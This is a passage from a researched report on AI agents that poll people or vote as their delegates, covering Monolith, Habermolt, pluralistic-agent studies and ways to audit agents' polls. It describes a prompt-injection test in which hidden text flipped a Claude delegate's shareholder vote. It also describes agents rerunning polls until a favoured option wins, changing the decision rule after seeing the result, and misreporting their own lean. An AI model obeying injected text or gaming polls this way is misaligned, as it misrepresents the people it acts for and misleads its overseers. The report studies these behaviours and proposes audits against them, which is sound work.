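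In round 9, Claude mostly chose demand-based parking fees (A), and GPT mostly chose free parking with stricter enforcement (E). The two options tied, and the site declared A the winner without explaining why. A had more of the sixteen individual answers and comes first in the alphabet. No people voted, though a single vote favouring E even slightly would have made E the winner.

Round 51 was a vote on what to improve next in Monolith's code. Claude mostly chose better security, and GPT 5.4 mini mostly chose more automated tests. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview split four to four between tests and reorganising the code. The site could record only one choice for Gemini, and it recorded tests. If it had recorded reorganising instead, with every share in the matrix unchanged, security would have won with 1.07 votes, against 0.98 for tests and 0.95 for reorganising. The way the site resolved Gemini's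 tie therefore determined which improvement Monolith would put first.

Treating each model as a block can also hide disagreement. In round 88, five of the 24 answers were not for safety-first street design (A), but A got all three votes because it was the most common answer from every model.

### What readers can check

Monolith publishes each person's ballot, the models' individual answers, the shares that everyone passed on, and what the result would have been without people. Readers can use these to redo the count and work out what would have changed the result, which was impossible for Claudius's naming vote or the AI Village's surveys. The round 1 page states that the person and the machines favoured different options, so readers wouldn't think that people had chosen A.

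The site's summary figures are less helpful. The site gives the human share of round 1 as 33% because one of the three votes came from a person. The figure would have been the same if that person had handed 95% of the vote to the models. MIT Media Lab's *Who Governs*, which covers all 16 rounds, also gives 33%, although only round 1 had a human voter and the human share averaged about 2% across the rounds. The same page does report that people changed none of the outcomes.

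The influence scores are more misleading because they put the person first, at 2.000, with each model at 1.786. A voter's score is 1 for their own vote plus whatever others pass to them. The calculation reproduces the published scores exactly if it also gives the "humans" and "models" groups one vote each to pass to their members. As the only human, the person receives that group's whole vote. Without these imaginary votes, the person scores 1.000, the lowest possible, and each model scores 1.143.

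The person's vote mattered little largely because turnout was low. The models have only two or three votes in total, so a dozen people who mostly agreed and cast their own votes would easily outvote the models. If those people gave most of their votes to the models, the models would still decide, even though the page would show a human share of about 80%.

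## AI delegates that interview people and then vote for them: Habermolt and pluralistic agents

On Habermolt, a public website from 2026, each AI agent votes on behalf of one person, whereas the models on Monolith voted for themselves. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later takes part in group decisions without asking again. The user is both the principal and the respondent, so the answers come from someone entitled to direct the agent. But the agent may use those answers months later, on a question the interview didn't cover.

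### From an interview to a vote

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the site during a research fellowship. When Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, described it, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. It works like this:

1. *Interview.* The agent chats with its user about political, social and ethical topics, one question at a time.
2. *Memory.* It writes whatever it thinks worth keeping into a free-text profile, which it uses in every later deliberation.
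3. *Joining.* On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. A user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
4. *Opinion.* It writes two to four sentences giving the user's position. Its instructions tell it to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging, and admit it if the profile gives no clear signal.
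5. *Statements and ranking.* The agent reads everyone's opinions and may propose a statement that the whole group could support. It then ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user.
6. *Winner.* The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method and shows the winning statement.
7. *Revision.* Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recounts. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a model judges most likely to misrepresent them.

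Interviewing people gives the agent a lot of influence over their answers. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give an example from a deliberation on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Low and Duys offer this as an illustration and did not measure the effect, but it fits what framing experiments have found.

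A slanted question could do more damage in Habermolt than in an ordinary poll, where it distorts one answer. The agent might write "wants strict limits on children's internet use" into the parent's profile and then rely on it in deliberations about school phones or age checks. The profile wouldn't show which question had produced that line. The rule against hedging could make this worse, because a torn parent would enter the deliberation as a supporter or an opponent unless the agent reported no clear position.

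### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method usually finds a winner even when rankings form a voting cycle. Suppose 15 agents rank three statements about social media for under-15s: ban it (A), allow it with a parent's consent (B), and pass no law but teach online safety at school (C).

- six rank A > B > C;
- five rank B > C > A;
- four rank C > A > B.

A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 11 to 4, and C beats A by 9 to 6. The method finds chains of wins from one option to another. A chain's strength is the number of agents on the winning side of its narrowest win. For each pair of options, the method compares the strongest chain in each direction.

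| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 10 | B beats C, C beats A: 9 | A |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 10 | C beats A: 9 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 11 | C beats A, A beats B: 9 | B |

A is ahead of both rivals, so the ban wins. In a three-way cycle, the method effectively ignores the narrowest win, here C's over A. If one option beats all the others directly, the method always chooses it.

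The method requires a complete ranking from every agent, but on Habermolt a new statement can arrive at any time. The site therefore inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking, and the agents can move it later. This starting position, which Low and colleagues call unbiased, favours neither end of a ranking but can still decide the result.

Suppose ten agents have ranked four statements, five in the order P, Q, R, S and five in the reverse order. An eleventh agent joins, writes a fifth statement and ranks it first. The site inserts the new statement third in each of the ten older rankings. Each original statement is then above it in five of those rankings and below it in the other five. With the eleventh agent's ranking, the new statement beats each of them six to five. It wins even though only its author has considered it and the site chose its place in the other ten rankings.

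In a less divided group, the leading statement would be in the top half of most rankings and would beat the newcomer. Agents can also correct the placement the next time they run. But Low and colleagues report that every agent has exactly one ranking on record for each deliberation it joined, which they cite as a sign that revisions are rare. Some statements may therefore have stayed where the site put them.

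### Whether the opinions belonged to the users

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. They used software to turn each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.745 | 766 |
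| On the user's own software, outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial profiles to draw on. The agents that users ran themselves could use other models, yet their opinions were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that language models tend to converge on such topics.

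Agents with longer profiles wrote slightly less distinctive opinions. The correlation between profile length and an opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15. This may be because people with long profiles are a less varied group.

However, the similarity scores don't measure how faithfully each agent represents its user. If someone reassigned every agent to a different user, the scores would stay the same, even though many of the opinions would now be wrong. And if ten users all support a ban for the same reason, ten faithful agents should write much the same thing. Similar opinions are a bad sign only if the users differ more than their agents do.

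Low and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is an imperfect proxy, but argue that the makeup of the user population can't by itself explain a marked gap between opinions from memory and opinions from interviews. It could explain more of the gap than they allow, because users who sent their agent to a particular deliberation had chosen the topic and probably had more distinctive views on it. With only 33 opinions, a few unusual users could also make a large difference. The 36 identical openings are harder to explain this way, since people rarely begin with the same four words, although two opinions can begin alike and still disagree.

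To test whether the winning statements represented users, Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using data from ten deliberations. Two AI judges, rather than the users themselves, read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a given statement represented the user better than one a model had written in a single step.

| | Preferred to the single-step statement, GPT-5.4 mini | Preferred, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Usable as policy, out of 5 (GPT, Claude) |
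|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winning statement | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| A model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements scored highest for representation with both judges. Low and colleagues conclude that a more specific statement is easier to act on but that agents "do not recognise it as theirs". Only the GPT judge's ratings support the second claim. The Claude judge preferred the specific statement to the single-step one 87% of the time, close to the 93% for Habermolt's. Both judges also relied on the stored profile, so a statement that repeated any misunderstanding the agent had of its user would have scored well.

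### Correcting a delegate

Users can correct these mistakes, but few do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content with what the agent said for them or may never have looked at it. Low and Duys lean towards the second explanation, since people have little reason to check if the result changes nothing.

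Users sent their agents only 15 criticisms, in 12 exchanges, nine of which ended in a saved revision. Some users toned down overly strong claims, for example by changing the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language because they couldn't understand their own opinion as written. Another objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. About half of the 12 exchanges followed an email that had picked out risky-looking opinions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

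A correction usually updates the profile and changes what the agent writes next, but not what it has already written. If an agent has repeated a mistake in thirty deliberations, its user has to find and fix all thirty. The site also has no way to distinguish an edit that corrects a misunderstanding from one that reflects a change of mind. A corrected misunderstanding should apply to old opinions as well, but a change of mind perhaps should not.

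The site also can't treat silence as consent. As in the law of ratification, people can't approve an act they don't know about, and Low and colleagues write that users don't need to be aware of most of the deliberations their agent joins.

### How people felt about having a delegate

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) did ask people in a larger study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited participants with quotas to match the US population and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each of the 746 people included in the analysis tried three ways of dividing an AI policy budget among four priorities, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. For the privacy topic, the priorities were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less data, and paying people for their data.

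| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Discussion | joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic Agents | gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them in a discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget by itself | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that Pluralistic Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from the questionnaire that people filled in after each process. Pluralistic Agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above Single AI and Direct Discussion scored 0.38 above it, and 0.26/0.38 is 68%. Other measures of satisfaction give lower figures, a little over half for the final comparison in the table and 40% for the ratings people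 gave during each process.

"Direct" discussion in this study meant talking to machines. It included no discussion among several people, so the study can't show how much of that experience a delegate reproduces. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine a discussion among several people, half preferred it and half preferred agents.

The study also doesn't show that the agents represented people accurately. Participants generally said the agents did, but those judgements explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and sending an agent. How assertive the agent was seems to have mattered more. People with less cooperative agents liked the delegate process better relative to speaking for themselves, and one participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

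People can also be satisfied with a process that misunderstood them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, those who answered an AI's questions felt better understood and missed more of its mistakes. In another part of the study by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people rated how well a policy represented them. They gave 4.65 out of 5 to the policy from their own agent's group and 3.97 to one from a group in which they had no agent. They also found the rule they most wanted in 69% of those other groups' policies. Much of their apparent representation would therefore have happened without an agent of their own.

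Even an agent that perfectly represents what its user said in the interview may end up defending a view that the user would have given up after hearing the others. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points during Direct Discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency, because no participants answered twice without a discussion in between.

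### Louder agents get more

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether users could gain influence by giving their agents different instructions. In 5,947 discussions, again with simulated people, they randomly varied how long, how cooperative and how analytical each agent's messages should be, whether it should state its user's preferred numbers, and when it spoke. They measured how similar the group's budget was to the one each simulated person had wanted. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% for the four priorities and the group settled on 25% for each, 20 points of the budget went to different priorities than that person wanted, so the similarity was 80.

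Agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, when they gave numbers, and when they spoke later. More analytical arguments made no difference. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

In a repeat with five of Google's Gemini models, people's preferred budgets were 75.0% similar to the budgets of their own groups and 68.8% similar to those of other groups, so having an agent in the discussion increased similarity by about 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. If that holds over the full range, writing 100 words per message instead of five adds about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent at all. Changing an agent from the most cooperative setting to the least adds about three points.

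Exaggerating a user's preferences worked no better than stating them accurately, and in the first experiment it worked worse. This gives users some reason to be honest, but no reason to be brief or polite. If everyone told their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, the advantage of doing so might cancel out, though Anthis and colleagues did not test this. Until then, users who hadn't thought of it would lose influence. In the study with real people, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

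### A standard for a good delegate

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a test that depends neither on satisfaction nor on similar wording. Roughly, a delegate is good if the group ends up with the outcome it would have reached with the person present. In simplified form,

gap = | E[v(outcome with the person)] − E[v(outcome with the delegate)] |

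In this formula, v is how much an outcome is worth to a member of the group, and E is the average over all the ways the discussion might go. A perfect delegate has a gap of zero for every member. It doesn't have to use the person's words, because a blunt objection and a polite one may have the same effect. Closely imitating those words isn't enough, though, since a small difference early in a discussion can grow into a large one by the end.

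Jarrett and colleagues tested delegates on records of 1,662 discussions in which groups of three to five people in the UK tried to agree on a statement. In each discussion, everyone wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The delegates replaced people only at the criticism stage. When the delegates had been trained on other people's criticisms, the final statements were about as valuable to the group as the originals. Another model estimated that value, so this test also lacked people's own judgements of the statements.

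Delegates without that training clearly reduced the value of the final statements, whether they replaced one person or the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues also had a larger model compare the new statements with the originals. There, trained and untrained delegates did about equally well when they replaced only one person, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. Any delegate can meet the standard if the group would have ignored the person anyway. The only human voter in Monolith's first round could not have changed the result, so a delegate voting at random would have represented that person perfectly by this measure. The full definition partly addresses this problem by taking the largest gap across a range of decision procedures, but the experiment used only one.

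It also matters how many people send delegates. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people support a social media ban, and their agents share a bias that switches a fifth of supporters' votes to opposition. If one supporter sends such an agent, the ban still passes with at least 549 votes. If everyone does, support falls to 440 and the ban fails, even though each agent would have passed the test alone. Errors in both directions do less harm because they partly cancel out. If the agents got a fifth of the votes wrong on each side, support would be 440 + 90 = 530, and the ban would still pass. Habermolt's look-alike opinions are therefore a greater worry than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

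Jarrett and colleagues tested groups made up entirely of delegates. With the larger model, the worst delegates fell 13% short of the best possible score when they replaced one person and 30% short when they replaced everyone.

### A proxy that changed its vote

A delegate also has to keep to the views of the person it represents when other people write the text it reads. The political scientist Andrew Hall describes a small test in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He worked with Claude to write down his views on how companies should be run, then asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 how to vote on a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting against it, for reasons Hall recognised as his own.

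He then hid text in the proposal that the model could read but people couldn't see. The text falsely claimed that large investors supported the proposal, and the agent now recommended voting in favour. He found a way to do this in about ten minutes. He says current models often detect hidden text and flag it as a problem, but not always.

This test covered one person and one proposal, and a coin flip would have had a 50% chance of matching his first vote. In a second test, he told a model to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, and it agreed with the firm on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. He still reversed its vote on a proposal to Disney by adding a visible section in which he claimed that major investors backed such ideas. Agents on Habermolt read opinions and statements written by other people's agents, so someone could try to sway them the same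 way, but Low and colleagues do not report testing for this.

### A prediction is not permission

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) treats sufficiently accurate representation as a requirement for an agent to extend a citizen's participation. Many people would say that accuracy isn't enough, even if the problems above were solved and an agent could predict its user's vote every time. A wife may know how her husband will vote, but she can't fill in his ballot while he is at work. Low and Duys acknowledge this objection that an agent can learn a person's preferences without having any authority to act on them.

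Habermolt's users give their agents some permission by creating them and deciding how often they join deliberations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a further step, in which voters would authorise software to cast their ballots. A broad permission can be valid. For example, a shareholder can let someone else vote on whatever comes up at a meeting, though the shareholder at least knows that the meeting is taking place.

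Users also need to know what kind of representative they are authorising. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system that mirrors what a person says they want from one that judges what would be best for them. A parent who asks an agent to pass on their opposition to a ban has authorised only the first kind. The second kind might support the ban if it judged that the parent's children would be better off with one.

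Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose letting AI agents represent voters, mainly for reasons that would apply even if every voter had consented. They accept that such agents might follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. But they argue that people who send an agent don't practise being citizens and miss the chance to change their minds by meeting those who disagree. The losing side also has little reason to accept a result it can't check. These objections are strongest for decisions the state enforces and much weaker for a team choosing an evening out.

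Low and Duys reply that the realistic alternative is often no say at all. A tenants' committee may settle a rent increase without hearing from most of the building, because most tenants don't have time for meetings. Low and Duys want agents to speak for those who would otherwise be absent, without replacing anyone who already takes part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) similarly considers AI representatives that stand in for people who abstain. It found that proportional voting methods were more robust to the representatives' errors than majority voting, but it calls people's own participation "irreplaceable".

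The reply is persuasive if what the agent says came from the absent tenant. If the agent fills the gaps in a thin profile with the model's usual opinion, the tenant still has no say, even though the minutes show otherwise. Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents could distort decisions while creating an appearance of broad participation. A committee that has received forty AI submissions may also see less reason to schedule its next meeting for a time when people can attend.

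Much depends on how the committee uses the submissions. Suppose ten tenants attend and forty send agents. If each agent has a vote, the agents can outvote everyone in the room, and a leaning they share could decide the rent. If the committee reads the forty opinions as it would read letters, the ten tenants still decide, but they may learn that a family on the fourth floor can't afford the increase, and they can then ask the family in person.

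## How to test whether a poll shaped the agent's decision

A manager who hears that the team chose the cooking class can't tell how much the agent influenced the result, and neither can a tenants' committee that receives forty AI submissions. The table compares the seven cases on standing, responsiveness and independence. "Cannot be judged" means the published facts fit both a pass and a failure.

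| Case | Principal | Who answered | Who wrote the options | Rule | Standing | Responsiveness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's questions | The user | The user | The agent | The user's pick decides | Held | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Gambles experiment | Each participant | The same person | The researchers | A model infers the person's tastes | Held | Held | Held |
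| Project Vend's naming vote | The project's overseers | Staff, some only through a colleague's report | Staff | Not stated | Held for the name, failed for the job of CEO | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| AI Village's trust survey | AI Digest's staff | 39 volunteers | The agents | A comparison of groups that did not exist | Failed | Failed | Cannot be judged |
| Flying club | The members | The members | Levine and Plott, who set the agenda | A series of majority votes | Held | Held | Failed |
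| Monolith, round 1 | MIT Media Lab | Two models and one invited person | Probably a model | Propagational proxy voting | Held | Failed for the person | Cannot be judged |
| Habermolt | Each user | Users in interviews, then their agents | The agents | Schulze method | Held in interviews, cannot be judged afterwards | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

In both the gambles experiment and Claude Code's sessions, one person answers about their own wishes, but the answers were clearly independent of the model's opinion only in the experiment. Ellis and Huang chose the pairs of gambles themselves and showed them in random order before any model had seen an answer, so no model could influence the participant. Claude Code writes its own options after reading the project, so its opinion could influence the replies. We also don't know how responsive it is to those replies, because Anthropic counted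 its reasons for stopping but not what it did with the answers.

The flying club and Monolith polls both used a slanted question. Club members could still have got a different fleet by voting differently, but Monolith's only voter could not have changed the result.

Independence is unknown in five of the seven cases, because nobody varied what the agent favoured and compared the answers.

### Changing what the agent favours

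The most direct test is an experiment. Before the agent writes its question, a coin flip decides whether it leans towards option A or option B. The effect of the lean is

P(choose A | lean A) − P(choose A | lean B).

This measure is 0 if the lean makes no difference and 1 if everybody follows it. It was 0.72 in the analysts' trial, where 86% of choices went with the lean.

The number of answers needed depends on how small an effect the test should be able to find. Suppose 60% of people choose A when the agent leans towards A, and 40% do when it leans towards B. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed under each lean (each *arm* of the experiment):

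n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages as fractions. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With 0.6 and 0.4,

n = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 94,

or about 100 answers per arm once a few turn out to be unusable. A 40-point effect takes only about 21 per arm, but a 10-point effect takes about 390. Finding no difference with 100 per arm would therefore not prove independence. The margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

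If each person always answers under the same lean, 200 answers from 20 people contain less information than 200 answers from different people. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the usual correction divides the total by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 71 independent answers. Flipping the coin separately for each question avoids most of this loss, because each person then answers under both leans.

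The coin flip will sometimes require the agent to recommend the option it considers worse. That is acceptable with volunteers, or when both options are sound, but not when an ordinary user has to live with the result. The agent can instead vary the wording or order of the options. Pollsters do this in *split-ballot* experiments, giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In a well-known example reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them.

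Low and Duys give the example of a parent who leans for or against a social media ban depending on the question. A split ballot could measure this effect. Habermolt's agents could open half of their interviews by asking about children's mental health and the other half by asking about the powers of the state. The site would need more interviews first, because Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. With 33 answers split between two versions, the test would have a good chance of detecting only an effect of about 45 percentage points or more.

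Shuffling the options can reveal only whether their order affects the answers. It would not have exposed the problem with the list that included a bowling alley an hour away, because the problem was which alley was listed, not where it appeared. An auditor can detect a slanted list without polling anyone by saving a copy of the agent just before it starts to compare venues, running it several times with each initial leaning, and comparing the questions it writes. If the alley round the corner appears only when the agent leans towards bowling, the list depends on the agent's leaning, but the auditor would still need people's answers to find out how much that matters.

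### Replaying the decision with different answers

An auditor can test whether the agent's decision depends on the replies, and doesn't need to contact the respondents again. The auditor switches off bookings and payments, restores the agent to the moment before the replies arrived, gives it different replies, and watches what it does. Language models vary from run to run, so each set of replies needs several runs.

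Eleven votes can split among three options in 78 ways. An agent that books whichever option gets the most votes would choose each one in 24 of them, and the other six are ties for first place. An agent that books the cooking class in all 78 is not responsive to the poll.

Swapping two totals can expose a less obvious fault, which is choosing a decision rule to suit the result. In the real poll, the cooking class beat bowling by five votes to four. If the auditor swaps those totals, the agent should book bowling. The agent has this fault if it instead decides that a run-off would be fairer.

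The replay also has to include everything the agent had already done. If it leaves out the deposit already paid on the cooking class, the agent may follow the altered votes perfectly, even though they could not have changed its decision in the original run.

MIT Media Lab publishes Monolith's results without human votes, which is a simple kind of replay. Only one round had a human ballot, so altering the ballots would reveal more than removing them.

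On Habermolt, an auditor could swap the profiles of a user who supports a social media ban and one who opposes it, then have both agents write their opinions again. If neither opinion changed, the agents would not be using what their users had told them.

An agent can run a similar test before it asks anyone, by filling in its own form with invented answers and running the planned analysis on them. If Opus 4.1 had done this analysis in the pilot that Tekofsky describes, it would have discovered, before 39 people answered the AI Village's survey, that the survey had no experimental conditions.

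### Asking the people who did not reply

To check standing, the agent should first compare the people who answered with a list of the people whose wishes count. For the team outing, the list has thirty names, and the agent would see that nobody on the late shift had replied. Even if the respondents match the team on shift and seniority, they may want different things from the people who didn't answer, and the agent can find that out only by asking some of those people.

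In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz showed how to do this without chasing everybody. Suppose the agent picks eight of the nineteen silent colleagues at random and keeps reminding them until all eight have answered. One wants the cooking class, six want bowling and one wants the escape room. Each of the eight represents 19/8, or about 2.4, silent colleagues, so the estimates for the whole team are:

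- cooking class: 5 + (1 × 19/8) = 7.4
- bowling: 4 + (6 × 19/8) = 18.3
- escape room: 2 + (1 × 19/8) = 4.4

The estimate for bowling could be off by about five people in either direction, but bowling would probably still win. The method depends on nearly all of the eight answering. If three of them never reply, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

The agent may also need to check that people wrote their own answers. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 of the 296 people who completed the gambles experiment for pasting text into their instructions for the AI. Some of the 23 may have written the text themselves in another program, so a rule like this can also remove genuine answers.

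### Writing down the plan before asking

Anyone who searches results for a pattern is likely to find one. In Monolith's rounds 6 to 16, as MIT Media Lab lists them, the first option won three of the four rounds that GPT 5.6 Luna wrote and none of the seven that Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 wrote. If those three wins had fallen among the eleven rounds at random, all three would have landed in GPT's rounds only about 2% of the time. This could suggest that GPT lists its favourite option first, but the 2% applies only if someone named the pattern before looking at the results. Someone searching the same table could equally have noticed a pattern in the last option, the longest option or Claude's rounds.

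Researchers guard against this with *preregistration*, which means filing a dated plan before they collect the data. Ellis and Huang filed theirs on the website AsPredicted. Researchers may still change a plan, but a good registry keeps the old version so that readers can see what changed and ask why. For example, the American Economic Association's RCT Registry shows that on April 30, 2025, the researchers behind an online experiment on the presence of AI agents cut their planned sample from 8,000 people to 1,000. They also replaced one of their main outcomes, how much people value engagement, with how much people value having their content shared. They may have had good reasons for both changes.

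An agent can write a short plan before it posts a poll. The plan should record which option the agent favours, whom it will ask, how it will count the votes, when it will stop, and what it will do for each result. If the agent can't think of a result that would change what it does, it has no reason to ask. For the team outing, the plan could be: "I favour the cooking class. I will message all thirty people and close the poll at five on Wednesday. I will book the option with the most votes and draw lots if there is a tie. If fewer than twenty people answer, I will book nothing and ask the manager."

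The agent should save the plan where the manager can read it but the agent can't edit it. Respondents should not see which option the agent leans toward until they have voted. MIT Media Lab shows Monolith's voters the models' result first, as a baseline for any later shift. This makes the models' lean easy to check but may sway voters.

An agent may misreport which option it leans toward, even unintentionally. Running the task several times without a poll is a better way to find out, because it shows which option the agent usually picks.

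A plan should also name a stopping point that the agent's tools allow. According to AI Digest, the free version of the Village's survey form accepted only ten responses. Staff paid $59 a month for a version that allowed 1,000. Without the upgrade, the poll would have sampled only the first ten people to reply.

The agent can borrow from existing standards when it reports a finished poll. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose who paid for a survey, who carried it out, the wording of the questions, the target population, how they found respondents, the dates, the number of responses and any weighting. Members may give a measure of precision for a sample of volunteers only if they explain the statistical model used to calculate it. AAPOR's Transparency Initiative recognises organisations that routinely disclose such details, but it does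 not certify the quality of their polls.

An agent could fit most of this into a few lines to the manager. It should also say which option it favoured, though AAPOR does not ask pollsters to do this. Readers can often guess what a survey's sponsor hoped to find, but the manager couldn't guess that the agent had ranked the cooking class first.

### Polling until the favoured answer appears

Without a fixed stopping point, an agent can get the result it wants from a series of perfectly fair polls. Suppose a large company is evenly divided between a cooking class and bowling. The agent asks a random group of people, always an odd number so that there can't be a tie, and repeats the poll with new people if bowling wins. Each poll is like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that the cooking class wins at least one of five polls is

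1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97%.

The agent can then report the poll that the cooking class won, and every number in its report will be correct.

This can also work for an option most people reject. If only 40% of the company prefer the cooking class, it will win a random poll of eleven people about 25% of the time, but it will win at least one of five such polls 76% of the time. If the agent combined all 55 answers, the cooking class would win only about 7% of the time.

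An agent that reruns a poll after a result it dislikes may not mean to deceive anyone. It might have noticed that few people from one department had answered. Rerunning the poll for that reason is reasonable if the agent would have noticed the same problem after a result it liked. The principal can better judge whether the rerun was reasonable if the agent reports every poll it ran. Asking the same people again is also a problem because they may be tired of the question or suspect that their first answer was unwelcome.

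### What the checks cost

Running all these checks would be excessive for a small decision such as naming a file. Reminding silent colleagues could delay the booking by days, and asking people too many questions can make their answers worse, because they start to ignore the questions or click on anything. An agent could routinely shuffle the options, record its lean and replay the decision, since these checks require nothing from the respondents.

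Checks that take up people's time make the most sense before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, based on Claude's classification of nearly a million actions. But a non-refundable deposit is also irreversible, so even a small booking may justify following up with the people who didn't answer the poll.

It also matters which actions people review. Habermolt's weekly email shows users the action that looks riskiest, which is a sensible way to find mistakes. If it sometimes showed a random action instead, the site could also estimate how common mistakes are, but users would more often review opinions that were fine.

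A one-off question to one person is the hardest to audit. When a programmer picks a login method once, nobody can observe what they would have picked if the agent had recommended the other method. Asking again with the recommendation reversed doesn't show this either, because the programmer remembers their first answer.

An auditor can test the agent's side by asking the agent to rewrite the question so that it leans the other way, and by rerunning its decision with a different answer. Testing the human side takes many answers. A programmer who answered three questions each working day would need about three months to give 200 answers, and the agent might have changed by then.

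A company can collect 200 answers much faster by combining many users, but the result would be an average, so it could not show whether a particular programmer follows every recommendation or none. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, but it can't reliably group requests into sessions when customers build their own agents on its API, so those customers would have to run the test themselves.

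### Tests of agents' questions so far

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies such tests to questions that agents ask during real tasks. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues comes closest, though its setting was artificial. Anthis and colleagues randomly varied their agents' instructions, but with simulated people.

Low and colleagues tested for order effects in AI judges. Each judge compared every pair of statements twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted only the verdicts that stayed the same. At first they used a single GPT judge, but its verdicts shifted noticeably depending on which model had written each statement. They then used one model to write all the new statements and added a second judge from another company. They report no similar check on the interviews in which Habermolt's agents ask people for their views.

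A developer could start with cases where a coding agent rates two options as about equally good, and randomly choose which one to label "recommended". Nobody would get worse advice, and a few hundred answers would show whether the label has a large effect.
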